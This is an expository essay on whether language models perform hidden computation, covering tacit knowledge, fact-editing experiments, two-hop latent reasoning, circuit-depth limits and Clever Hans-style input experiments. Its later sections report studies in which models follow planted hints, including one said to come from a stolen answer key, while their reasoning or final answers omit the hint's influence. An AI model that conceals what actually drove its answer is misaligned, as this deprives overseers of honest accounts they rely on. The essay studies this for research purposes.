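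Wright had a different worry, that a shared state might respond only to the word and not to its meaning. The state in the speaker that the ten sentences with *a* share could be a detector for the letter. Damaging the detector would make all ten sentences fail together, even though it contained nothing about John. Revision is again more informative than loss, because a change that makes the ten sentences about Jack instead of John must at some point affect how the system interprets *a*.

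### Davies's three constraints

In 1990 Davies set out general conditions for tacit knowledge, with artificial neural networks in mind. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, explains them with an imaginary network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". Many different prompts are about the Eiffel Tower, and many others are about the Brandenburg Gate. The network tacitly knows where these things are if it meets three constraints:

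- Semantic description: the inputs and outputs stand for something. Here they are sentences and the names of cities.
- Causal systematicity: where several inputs and outputs share a pattern in their meaning, they also share a cause. Davies asked for "a component mechanism or processor that operates as a causal common factor". One component has to take part in every answer about the Eiffel Tower, and another in every answer about the Brandenburg Gate.
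- Syntactic structure: inputs that share the pattern also share a physical property, which makes the network send them to the same component. ("Syntactic" has nothing to do with grammar here.)

A network that had memorised each prompt separately would give the same answers but fail the second constraint, like Evans's speaker with the list. Davies's account is also less demanding than Quine's notion of guidance, because the rule doesn't have to be stated anywhere in the system. The system needs only a structure that matches the rule and produces the behaviour.

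Davies thought the neural networks of his time could not meet the syntactic constraint. They represented a word as a pattern of activity over many units, and the pattern changed with context. For example, the pattern for "coffee" differed slightly between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". If the patterns for a word share no property, nothing guarantees that they engage the same component. Without that guarantee, Davies saw no basis for causal systematicity.

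Budding replies that the constraint is too strict. Language models give words with similar meanings similar vectors, and she argues that this similarity is enough for the network to recognise similar inputs and process them in a similar way. She may be conceding more to Davies than she needs to about single words. A standard transformer first looks up one fixed vector for each token, so repeated tokens do start with an identical property, and context changes their vectors only in later layers. Paraphrases support her weaker constraint better, because they can mean the same thing while sharing few words.

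Similar vectors don't guarantee that a network processes two words in the same way. "Hot" and "cold" occur in similar contexts and tend to have similar vectors, but a network that treated them alike would make bad mistakes. Similarity between vectors makes systematic processing possible, and we need experiments to find out whether a particular model has it.

### Editing a fact

Budding's main evidence comes from Meng and colleagues, who in 2022 published a method for changing single facts in early language models such as GPT-J. They began with causal tracing, corrupting the network's activations so that it no longer completed "The Eiffel Tower is located in" correctly, then restoring the original activations a few at a time to find which ones brought back "Paris". Activations in the feedforward networks of the middle layers were especially important.

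Meng and colleagues suggested that these networks work like a store of keys and values. The key is a vector *k* that the network computes at the last token of the subject, here "Tower". A matrix of parameters *W* turns the key into a value, *v* = *Wk*, which contains properties of the subject such as its location. To move the tower to Rome, the researchers looked for a new value *v*\* that would make the model answer "Rome", and then changed the matrix so that the old key produced the new value. In simplified form, the new matrix is

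*W*\* = *W* + (*v*\* − *v*)*u*ᵀ, where *u* is a vector chosen so that *u*ᵀ*k* = 1.

Multiplying *W*\* by *k* gives *v*\*, as intended. For any other key *k*′, the output changes by (*u*ᵀ*k*′)(*v*\* − *v*). The number *u*ᵀ*k*′ should be near 1 when *k*′ comes from a rewording of a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, so the output gets nearly the whole change. It should be near 0 when *k*′ comes from a sentence about something else, so the output barely changes.

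The researchers correct one entry and check which other answers change with it, which is very close to Davies's test of revision. Budding reports that the edits carried over to paraphrases in most cases and left most unrelated facts alone. A network that had memorised every sentence separately would have changed only the edited sentence. Budding calls the evidence compelling but preliminary, and concludes that at least some language models can have tacit knowledge of facts.

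The experiment gives good evidence that different sentences about the Eiffel Tower pass through a common component, but weaker evidence that the original fact was stored there. Hase and colleagues (2023) repeated the work and found that edits elsewhere succeeded about as well as edits at the place causal tracing had picked out. An edit adds a strong new signal to the residual stream, and this signal may override a fact the network stores elsewhere or in several layers. Budding accepts that tracing may not reliably find the common factor and that the factor may span more than one layer.

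Paraphrases are also a fairly easy test, because most of them repeat the subject's name and so produce a similar key. *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) used a harder test, editing facts and then asking about their consequences. If an edit gives Britain a new prime minister, for example, the model should also change its answer about whom the prime minister is married to. The editing methods of the time did well on the edited facts but failed badly on questions like this. Success with paraphrases therefore doesn't establish that researchers have found the one entry on which every use of a fact depends. The failures don't show that models store facts in isolation, however, because the original facts may be better connected than the edited ones.

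### Is it knowledge?

Evans thought that tacit knowledge was very different from ordinary belief. In an example that Wright retells, a rat avoids a poisonous food that once made it sick. The rat's supposed belief that the food is poisonous only keeps it away from the food. A person who believes that something is poisonous can also warn her family, take small doses to build up resistance, or give it to an enemy, depending on what else she believes and wants. Evans held that a speaker's tacit grasp of grammar is like the rat's state, because it serves only to produce and understand sentences.

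Stephen Stich made a similar distinction in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (1978). Subdoxastic states help to produce our beliefs, but we can't report them, and they are largely cut off from our general reasoning. Suppose a linguist is convinced that if a certain rule *r* is part of English grammar, then Chomsky is seriously mistaken. If she comes to believe that *r* is part of English grammar, she will probably conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. But if her mind merely uses *r* to process sentences, without her believing that it is part of the grammar, she won't draw that conclusion.

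Both of Stich's criteria apply to language models with little change. We can ask whether a model can report a state, and whether the state affects answers to many kinds of question or only one. Isolation comes in degrees. A fact that a model uses in paraphrases but not in further inferences is less isolated than the rat's aversion, but more isolated than a person's ordinary belief.

The 2020 essay goes further than Evans and denies that tacit knowledge is any form of knowledge. It argues that knowing something involves concepts and reasons, but the speaker in Evans's example doesn't have to understand what an axiom is, and she couldn't offer one as her reason for taking *Fa* to mean that John is bald. This is a reasonable objection to the name "tacit knowledge". However, the views of Evans, Stich and the essay are all compatible with the causal claim that one thing inside the speaker produces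 her understanding of all ten sentences, and that if she lost it she would no longer understand any of them. Budding keeps this claim and sets aside the dispute about whether to call it knowledge.

In *Consciousness, Explanatory Inversion, and Cognitive Science* (1990), John Searle objected that a state can be mental only if it is accessible, at least in principle, to consciousness. A thought always presents its object in a particular way. For instance, someone who has never heard of chemistry can want water without wanting H₂O. Searle held that facts about neurons alone could not settle whether she wants water or H₂O, so an unconscious desire can only be a brain state that is able to cause the right conscious one. The hidden rules of grammar and the unconscious inferences of vision can never become conscious, so he concluded that they are not mental states.

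Searle gave the example of the reflex that keeps our eyes steady. When the head turns one way, the eyes turn the other way by the same amount. He thought this mechanism only behaves as if it were unconsciously following the rule "move the eyes as far as the head, in the opposite direction". His principle is hard to apply because it depends on what "in principle" allows. He counted repressed desires as mental because something merely blocks them from consciousness, so a defender of Chomsky could ask how we know that nothing similar blocks the rules of grammar.

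Even if Searle is right about the word, the reflex still has to detect how far the head moves and produce a matching eye movement, and physiologists can study how. Likewise, a language model's state for "Texas" can lead to "Austin" whether or not the state is mental. Quine's demand for evidence, Davies's nutrients and the results of Hase and colleagues are more serious problems for a claim about hidden computation, because each gives a reason to doubt that the proposed rule, rather than some other structure, produced the behaviour.

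In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), Searle argued separately that nothing is a computer by virtue of its physics alone, because someone has to treat its states as symbols. The wall behind him, he wrote, contains so many moving molecules that some pattern among them must match the structure of the word processor WordStar. But such a match only fits the wall's behaviour, in Quine's sense. Changing the molecules that supposedly stand for one letter would not make the rest of the wall do what WordStar does with another. Searle accepted that a stricter definition of computation, with requirements about cause and effect, might exclude the wall, but he thought that treating states as symbols would still depend on an observer. Even if he was right, whether changing one state in a network changes all of its answers about the Eiffel Tower does not depend on how anyone describes that state.

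## Inferring hidden steps from the task and the architecture

Outsiders can't edit the parameters of a commercial model, so they often reason from what it gets right. Such an argument usually has this form:

1. The model answers correctly in cases it cannot have memorised.
2. A correct answer in these cases requires a certain step, *g*.
3. So the model computes *g*.

Suppose we ask a model which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. If the model immediately answers "radon", and no text in its training data connects Tesla with radon, it seems the model must have worked out the number 86 first. The argument is valid, but both premises are harder to establish than they look.

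### Ruling out memory and guesswork

The Tesla question is a two-hop question, because the answer to one factual question supplies the subject of the next. The intermediate answer, here 86, is called the bridge. In 2023 Press and colleagues described a "compositionality gap", in which models failed such questions although they could answer both parts separately. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews this work and notes that the failures varied with topic and set-up in later studies, including one by Yang and colleagues in 2024.

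The successes were doubtful too. Suppose we ask a model which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The answer is the United States, which hosted the 1984 Games. But a model could give that answer because Johansson is American, without working out that she was born in 1984.

Researchers can catch some shortcuts by deleting part of the question. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) describes a set of 82,020 two-hop questions, such as who is married to the performer of "Imagine". The bridge is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. The researchers tried the questions without their starting point, which here is the song. A model that still answers "Yoko Ono" is probably naming a famous spouse, so they discarded such cases. This control misses a model that has read somewhere that the performer of "Imagine" is married to Yoko Ono, because that model needs the full question,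 as does a model that works through both steps.

Invented facts are a stricter control, since no existing text can have combined them. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models combined two made-up facts without writing out any reasoning, provided the facts had appeared together in training or in the prompt. This is strong evidence that some models can do two-hop reasoning silently. However, the paper warns that an artificial set-up can also produce misleading failures, because models learn most of their facts in other ways.

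*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (January 2026), the source of the Tesla question, therefore returned to real facts but made the answers hard to guess. Always giving the most common answer would score below 5 percent, and the author tried to pair facts that few texts would mention together. The author also avoided describing a bridge with a phrase that is effectively another name for it. For instance, "the 17th US president" is such a common way to introduce Andrew Johnson that a question describing him this way is closer to one hop than two.

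Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60 percent of the two-hop questions correctly and 34 percent of the three-hop ones. Claude Opus 4 got 31 and 7 percent, and OpenAI's much older GPT-4 got 9.7 and 3.9 percent. At four hops, every model was at or near chance. The Gemini figures are less certain, because users can't turn off that model's written reasoning. An answer counted as wrong if any reasoning came back with it, but there is a small chance that the service sometimes left the reasoning out of its response.

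Claude Opus 4.5 was right 85.7 percent of the time when it had to add two numbers it had to recall, such as the atomic number of uranium and Euler's age at death, but only 7.3 percent of the time when it also had to turn a similar sum into the name of an element. We would expect this drop if the model has to finish the sum before it can look up the element.

Newer models can do more. Subramani, in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without …*, wrote 24 questions in September 2026 and told two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, to answer them at once. OpenAI's service reported no reasoning tokens for any answer. Several questions asked for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the one after whom a certain city's airport is named, and Subramani made the city progressively harder to identify:

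| How the question identifies the city | Astra correct | Sol correct |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but on the longest river through Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

If Astra had reached the answer without working out the city, these changes should have made little difference. The falling scores suggest that it worked through the clues, although longer questions may be harder for other reasons. The 20 percent in the last row is weak evidence, because most surnames have four to nine letters and a guess among the six corresponding elements would be right about one time in six. Subramani describes the study as informal and accepts that Astra may have answered some questions without doing every step.

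Not every language model has this ability. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), researchers trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens and gave them a much easier task. Three sentences gave people's birth years, three more said who was born in the same year as whom, and a final sentence asked for someone's year. No model reliably beat the 33.3 percent that guessing would score. Claude Opus 4.5 followed two or three links perfectly in the January study when its prompt repeated the question and tables of all the facts. The first premise therefore needs testing for each model.

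### Different routes to a correct answer

The second premise can fail even when the model has memorised nothing. *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, a post from September 2026, describes a test that uses random calculations. The prompt gives starting values for a few variables and then a long list of instructions such as *b* = *b* − *d*. The model has to state a final value immediately, which seems to require working through every step.

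But on some long calculations with a single variable, Astra appeared to predict the result by statistical tricks without doing all the steps. Multiplication and division make such predictions easier. For example, if a late instruction multiplies by 0, the earlier steps don't affect the result. The author then wrote versions of the task with operations that can produce any value, such as swapping two variables. Every model scored lower on these, though Astra still did about three times as well as the others.

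It is hard to say exactly which tricks a large model uses. Small networks trained on one task are easier to study. The best-known such task is addition modulo *p*, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by *p*. Hours on a clock add modulo 12, so six hours after 8 o'clock is 2 o'clock. Researchers usually choose a prime *p* for the networks.

The obvious method is to add the numbers and subtract *p* if the total is too large. Some transformers use angles instead. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) refers to their method as the Clock algorithm, the one that Kantamneni and Tegmark believe larger models use on a helix. For inputs *a* and *b*, and an angle *w* = 2π*k*/*p* where *k* is a whole number, the network does the following:

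1. It represents *a* by cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), and *b* by cos(*wb*) and sin(*wb*).
2. It multiplies these to get cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*), and sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*).
3. It gives each possible answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest when *c* is the correct remainder.

For 5 + 4 modulo 7 with *k* = 1, each unit is a turn of about 51.4 degrees, so 5 lies at 257.1 degrees on a circle and 4 at 205.7. Their cosines are −0.223 and −0.901, and their sines are −0.975 and −0.434. Step 2 gives a cosine of 0.201 − 0.423, or about −0.22, and a sine of about 0.97, which is the point at 102.9 degrees that represents 2. In step 3, the answer 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.62, and the rest score below zero. The network never subtracts 7, because a full turn brings the angle back to where it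 started. With larger primes the scores are closer together (with *p* = 59, a neighbour scores 0.994), so networks add up scores for several values of *k*.

Someone who knew only this algorithm might conclude that a network has to multiply cosines to get the right answer. But *The Clock and the Pizza* found that similar networks often use another method, the Pizza algorithm, which starts by averaging the two points on the circle. By a standard identity, the average is

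cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × (cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2)).

For 5 and 4, the average lies halfway between them, at 231.4 degrees. Doubling that angle gives 462.9 degrees, or 102.9 after subtracting a full turn, so the answer is again 2. The network gets this answer without multiplying a cosine of *a* by a cosine of *b*.

The two algorithms produce different activations. The sums 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 both equal 2 modulo 7, and the averages of the two pairs of points lie in the same direction from the centre of the circle. But the average of 6 and 3 is only 0.22 from the centre, compared with 0.90 for 5 and 4, so a Pizza network gets a weaker signal from 6 and 3, while a Clock network gets equally strong signals from both pairs. The algorithm a network learned depended on its width and the strength of its attention. Many networks ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm at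 once.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) presents both methods as versions of a more general one, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how a few remainders can identify a number. For example, 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. A prime such as 59 can't be split into smaller factors, but a network can use approximate groupings instead. In one Pizza network, some neurons responded to numbers about 3.93 (59/15) apart, so a neuron that was strongly active for one number was also active for the numbers 4 above and 4 below it. Groups of neurons with different spacings all contributed to the final scores, and a Clock network showed the same pattern.

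So whether the second premise is true depends on how finely we describe the step. It is false if the step is multiplying cosines, but both kinds of network do combine several rough groupings. Even this broader description came from looking inside networks. The task doesn't require combining groupings, since a table of all 3,481 sums modulo 59 would also give the right answers.

### What fits into one forward pass

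The architecture can rule out some procedures. In an ordinary transformer, information moves only upwards through the layers during a forward pass. If each step needs the result of the one before and takes at least one layer, a network with 60 layers can do at most 60 steps in sequence, though it can do many more in parallel. This may be why the models in the January study were better at adding several recalled facts than at chaining the same number of hops.

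The order of the layers also matters. If the layers that can recall John Lennon's wife come before the layer where the network identifies Lennon as the performer of "Imagine", the network finds the bridge too late to use it. This would explain the earlier finding, cited in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, that models often retrieve the right bridge but don't use it in the higher layers. Writing "John Lennon" would solve the problem, because the name would then enter the first layer as new input. But this explanation assumes that models process the hops in layer order, as Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to do in the Dallas example, and *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) treats that assumption as an open question.

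Theorists have made the limit on depth precise by comparing transformers with threshold circuits, which consist of gates that each output 1 if enough of their inputs are 1. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) proves that threshold circuits of fixed depth can simulate any transformer with a fixed number of layers, as long as the precision of the transformer's numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. The number of gates may grow polynomially with the input length, but the longest path through the circuit stays the same length. The class of problems that such circuits can solve is called TC⁰.

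*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) outlines how proofs of this kind work. We replace each operation in a layer with a small circuit, then connect the circuits for all *L* layers. If each layer needs a circuit of depth at most *d*, the whole circuit has depth at most *L* × *d*, however long the input is. Attention may have to average a long list of numbers, which threshold gates can do at fixed depth. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to precision far beyond what is practical.

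Suppose a prompt lists the direct roads between many towns and asks whether we can get from one town to another. According to *Let Me Think!* (2025), the circuit result is evidence that a transformer of fixed depth can't solve this problem directly for inputs of every size. The result doesn't prove this, because nobody has shown that the problem is outside TC⁰, though most theorists believe it is.

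A model with *L* layers that writes *T* tokens of reasoning can pass information through as many as *L* × *T* layers in sequence. But *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that very short reasoning doesn't take a transformer beyond TC⁰. Suppose the reasoning contains at most *c* log *n* tokens for an input of length *n*, and the vocabulary has *V* tokens. There are then about *V*^(*c* log *n*) = *n*^(*c* log *V*) possible sequences of tokens, which is polynomial in *n*. A circuit can therefore check them all in parallel and keep the one in which each token is what the transformer would have written.

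The same work shows that extra padding tokens don't take a transformer beyond TC⁰ either, but meaningless text can still help real models. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that text such as "Filler: 1 2 3" raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on maths problems from 45 to 51 percent when the model had to answer without reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro's 60 percent on two-hop questions also relied on filler, a count from 1 to 300, and the model scored 46 percent without it. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because filler gives the network more room to work in parallel, and a real network may otherwise have too little room to do everything its depth allows.

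### From theorems to actual models

The circuit results describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. If the usual conjectures are true, any given transformer will fail on some large enough road map, but the theorem doesn't establish whether that means ten towns or ten million. With ten towns, no route needs more than nine roads, so a network could follow one road per layer. It could also find all pairs of towns within two roads of each other, then four, then eight, then sixteen, which takes only four rounds. For inputs up to any fixed length, a large enough table of answers would also work.

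*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) gets figures for actual models by counting operations. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, that a model can carry out between one readable token and the next. Operations that can happen in parallel count as one step. Adding eight numbers therefore takes three steps, because a circuit can add them in pairs, then add the four results in pairs, then add the last two.

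Google's Gemma 3 27B has a calculated depth of at most 11,322 + 20 log₂ *T*, where *T* is the number of tokens in the text. The bound is 11,662 at the maximum text length. The true depth may be lower, because a shallower circuit might compute the same function. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* uses a similar measure and puts every open-source model with written reasoning at 17,000 or below.

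These operations are much smaller than steps of reasoning, so we can infer little from the bound about how many hops a model can manage. For example, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. But in the first version of the random-calculation test, Astra could handle calculations about seven times as long as GPT-4 could.

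Part of the explanation may be that Astra reportedly uses some of its layers more than once. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model …*, describes this "looped" design, in which the output of a block of layers goes back into the same block without the model writing anything. The machine learning writer Raschka points out that looping adds hidden computation just as extra ordinary layers would, and two passes through 60 layers are about as deep as one pass through 120. But Subramani suggests that Astra's success may come partly from the second pass giving the network another chance to recall facts stored in its early layers. This would help when the first pass finds a bridge too late. This is still a guess, since OpenAI has not published the details of the design.

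Some looped designs could also make a limit on depth per token misleading. In an ordinary transformer, a layer can't read what higher layers computed at earlier positions. *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* describes looped models in which the first pass at one token can read results from a later pass at an earlier token. The chain of hidden steps can then grow with the length of the text, even if the text is meaningless filler. Pachocki's statement doesn't make clear whether his figure covers one token or a whole answer.

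Even a firm limit of 11,662 operations rules out few ways of checking whether 91 is prime. A network could not try a million divisors one after another, but trial division, the difference of two squares and plain recall would all fit into one forward pass. We can use theory to find possible methods, but it seldom narrows them to one. To find out which one a model uses, we need inputs on which the methods give different results, or evidence from the activations.

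## Experiments that change the input

Someone who can't look inside a system can still experiment on it by changing one part of the input, keeping the rest the same and comparing the outputs. Psychologists developed this method on animals and people long before anyone used it on language models, and two of their best-known studies show how much it can establish about a hidden process.

### Clever Hans

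Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin who seemed to do arithmetic, read and recognise musical notes, answering by tapping his foot. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, believed Hans worked out the answers himself. In 1904 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst began to test this for a scientific commission. According to Skeptical Inquirer (2013), most of his experiments compared trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which he did not.

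A horse that could calculate would do equally well whether or not the questioner knew the answer. Pfungst reports in *Clever Hans* that 90 to 100 percent of the horse's answers were right when the questioner knew them, but at most 10 percent were right when he didn't. Pfungst attributed those correct answers to chance.

So Hans depended on the questioner, but this comparison didn't show how. Von Osten thought the horse could hear a question even if someone only spoke it inwardly. But Hans still tapped the right number when Pfungst didn't ask the question at all, so the cue had to come while he was tapping. Pfungst then fitted the horse with large blinders. Hans was right in 89 percent of the 56 tests in which he could see the questioner, and in only two of the 35 in which he certainly couldn't.

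An experiment meant to remove a cue has to actually remove it, and an earlier attempt with smaller blinders may not always have done so. In 39 of its 108 tests, nobody could tell whether Hans had peered over the edge, and he was right in 72 percent of those. He was right in 24 percent of the 25 tests in which he definitely couldn't see the questioner. Counting the doubtful tests as "not seen", as von Osten did, would suggest that Hans was right about 53 percent of the time without seeing the questioner.

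Pfungst found the cue by watching von Osten, who bent his head slightly forward after asking a question and jerked it very slightly up when Hans reached the right number. Hans started tapping at the first movement and stopped at the second. Other successful questioners made the same movements, also without meaning to. When a questioner deliberately suppressed them, Hans failed, and anyone who knew the signals could make him tap any number. Observers with stopwatches checked whether the jerk came before the horse stopped. The order was clear for Pfungst and one other questioner, but much less so for von Osten, whose movements were the smallest.

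### Timing a search through memory

Half a century later, Sternberg (1966), in *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory*, studied a process that takes people a fraction of a second. Eight students memorised between one and six digits, then saw a test digit and pulled one lever if it was in the list and another if it wasn't. They made mistakes on only 1.3 percent of trials, so their answers gave little away about how they searched. Their response times were more informative. For a list of *s* digits, the mean time in milliseconds was close to

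*T*(*s*) = 397.2 + 37.9*s*,

which gives about 435 milliseconds for one digit and 625 for six.

Sternberg inferred that people compare the test digit with the remembered digits one at a time, taking about 38 milliseconds per comparison. The other 397 milliseconds cover everything that doesn't depend on the length of the list, such as seeing the digit and pulling the lever.

Sternberg concluded that the search is exhaustive, meaning that people go through the whole list even after they have passed the matching digit. If they stopped at the match, and the test digit was equally likely to be anywhere in the list, a "yes" would take (1 + 2 + … + *s*)/*s* = (*s* + 1)/2 comparisons on average, while a "no" would take all *s*. Each extra digit would then add 38 milliseconds to a "no" but only 19 to a "yes". For lists of two to six digits, however, the two slopes differed by only 3.1 milliseconds,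 with a standard error of 3.2. Sternberg pointed out that an exhaustive search could be efficient, because if checking for a match is slow, it's better to check once at the end than after every comparison.

People might instead compare all the digits at once and answer when the slowest comparison finishes. Sternberg's times rose too fast for this explanation if the comparisons are independent. Such comparisons would also take longer with longer lists, because the slowest of six tends to be slower than the slowest of two, but there is a mathematical limit on how fast the mean time can rise.

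This argument doesn't cover comparisons that slow each other down. Suppose people compare all the digits at once, but the comparisons share a fixed capacity equally. With six digits, each comparison runs at a sixth of its full speed, so all six finish after 6 × 37.9 milliseconds. If people answer only when all the comparisons have finished, their response times follow Sternberg's line exactly, for both "yes" and "no" answers.

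The main rival to Sternberg's account today is also parallel. *Introspection during short-term memory scanning* (Reyes and Sackur, 2018) describes work by McElree and Dosher, who found that, within each list length, people could retrieve every item equally easily except the last, which was easier. McElree and Dosher concluded that people access all the items directly, in a way that only mimics a search. Reyes and Sackur report a consensus in favour of direct access, but Sternberg was still arguing against it in 2016.

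Sternberg's students said they had silently rehearsed the digits. He thought this rehearsal was probably separate from the search, because the search covers 25 to 30 digits a second, about four times as fast as people can say digits to themselves. In his view, rehearsal keeps the list in memory so the search can use it. The students may therefore have correctly described something they were doing, but not the process Sternberg was measuring.

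In one task, Reyes and Sackur asked people to judge which of two letters came later in a list and to report how many letters they had scanned. People reported scanning fewer letters when the right answer was near the end of the list, which fits the usual explanation that they search backwards from the end. But response time statistically accounted for 68 percent of this effect, so people may have partly inferred how much they had scanned from how long they had taken.

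Timing is much less useful with a language model, because a forward pass in an ordinary transformer goes through the same layers whether the question needs one hidden step or three. Researchers can instead vary the number of steps and measure accuracy, as Subramani did with increasingly indirect descriptions of Belgrade. They can also add something to the prompt that should not change the answer, and check whether it does.

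### Hints in the prompt

In 2023 Turpin and colleagues built biases into prompts, such as a suggested answer that supposedly came from an expert. These changed the models' answers, but the models' written reasoning didn't mention the biases. Those models are long out of date, but researchers still use the experimental design.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two models trained to reason at length, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They added six kinds of hints to questions from MMLU and GPQA, two collections of multiple-choice exam questions, and examined the responses in which a hint had changed the answer. Claude's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25 percent of these responses and R1's in 39 percent. Reasoning that omitted the hint was usually longer, so length does not indicate that an explanation is complete.

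Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the experiment to 12 models with publicly available parameters, several of them released in late 2025 or early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six hints, which makes 41,832 runs. For each question, Young picked one wrong answer at random, and all six hints pointed to it. For example, one hint attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, another claimed that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and a third said that it came from unauthorised access to the answer key. Young counted a response as influenced if the answer differed from the one without the hint and matched the hint. The measure of interest was

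faithfulness rate = (influenced responses whose reasoning acknowledges the hint) / (all influenced responses).

The overall rate was 69.7 percent, or 7,161 of 10,276 influenced responses. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash had the lowest rate, 39.7 percent, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale the highest, 89.9 percent. Model size predicted the rate poorly. The rate depended heavily on the kind of hint. It was 79.4 percent for the stolen answer key, 53.9 percent for the professor and 35.5 percent for the earlier conversation. Young also cites Cornish and Rogers's study of logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints and fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones.

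DeepSeek-R1 scored 39 percent in Chen's experiment and 74.8 percent in Young's, so these rates do not show that models became more candid after 2025. Young suggests that the newer experiment used more explicit hints and a broader standard of acknowledgment, and that the company serving the model may have updated it.

The measured rate of acknowledgment depends heavily on the standard used. Young's main figures come from Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second procedure searched the same responses for telltale phrases, then asked three other models about the rest. For the professor hint, it gave a rate of 97.3 percent, compared with 53.9 percent from Claude. If a model writes that a professor favours C and then argues for C on other grounds, the phrase search counts this as an acknowledgment, even though a reader would not learn that the hint had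 changed the answer.

Readers who see only the final answer are much less likely to learn about the hint. By a rough keyword count, the reasoning mentioned the hint in about 87.5 percent of influenced responses on average, and the final answer in about 28.6 percent. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young thinks this suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress any mention of it in their answers. But the answers may omit the hint just because they are short summaries of the reasoning, and a keyword count can't distinguish that from suppression.

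### Which answers did the hint change?

Suppose a researcher gives a model 100 questions, each with and without a hint. The model picks the hinted answer 20 times without the hints and 62 times with them, so the hints clearly have an effect. If no hint makes the model reject the answer it suggests, the model would have given 20 of the 62 answers anyway, and the hints changed the other 42.

The hints could have produced slightly more than 42 of the 62 answers. If hints also put the model off an answer it would otherwise have picked on *c* questions, they must have produced 42 + *c* of the 62 to give the same totals. For example, if *c* is 5, they produced 47.

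Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the researcher can't tell which answers the hint changed just by comparing the two sets. Suppose that on every question the model has a 20 percent chance of picking the hinted answer without the hint and a 62 percent chance with it. On about 50 of the 100 questions, it will pick the hinted answer only with the hint (0.8 × 0.62), and on about 8, only without it (0.2 × 0.38). The difference is 42 again, but the researcher would see about 50 apparent successes for the hint. Asking twice without any hint would produce the same switch on about 16 questions (0.8 × 0.2), so a single switched answer doesn't show whether the switch would have happened anyway.

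The average also doesn't show how the effect is spread across questions. The hint might raise the chance from 20 to 62 percent on every question. Or it might raise it from 20 to 90 percent on 60 of the questions and do nothing on the other 40, which gives the same total, 54 + 8 = 62. The researcher could find out which questions the hint affects by asking each one many times, with and without the hint. For a particular answer to one of those questions, this would still give only a probability that the hint made the difference.

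Leaving out a hint makes an explanation unfaithful only if the hint changed the answer. Suppose 31 of 62 responses acknowledge the hint, which looks like a rate of 50 percent. If the hint changed only 42 of the answers, and all 31 acknowledgments are among those, the rate is 31 out of 42, or 74 percent. The other 20 responses don't count because the hint did not change their answers.

Young's design avoids much of this problem because it counts only answers that changed and uses a temperature of zero, which removes most of the randomness. But each question was run only once without a hint, so some switches may have had other causes, such as the extra text itself. One check would be to count how often the models switched to a wrong answer that the hint did not name. If they rarely did, accidental switches to the hinted answer are probably rare too.

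Averages over people can mislead in the same way. If each person learns something suddenly but at a different moment, the group's average rises smoothly. Grandy, Lindenberger and Werkle-Bergner (2017), in *When Group Means Fail*, tested whether Sternberg's model holds for individuals. They gave 32 young adults 1,488 trials each over eight sessions. In the first session, the model fitted the group's average, but each person's data were too noisy to show whether it fitted that person. By the last three sessions the individual data were reliable, and the model fitted only 13 of the 32. Practice may have changed how some people searched, so we can't conclude that only 13 searched exhaustively at the start. But the group's good fit in the first session was no evidence that everyone did.

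### Cutting short or corrupting the reasoning

Hint experiments test for influences that the written reasoning leaves out. We can also test whether the model uses the reasoning it does write. Suppose we ask a model how many unbroken eggs a shop has left if it starts with 3 boxes of 12 and 5 eggs break. The model writes that 3 × 12 is 36, then that 36 − 5 is 31, and answers 31. A researcher can cut the reasoning off after the first step and make the model answer immediately. If it still answers 31, it didn't need to write the second step.

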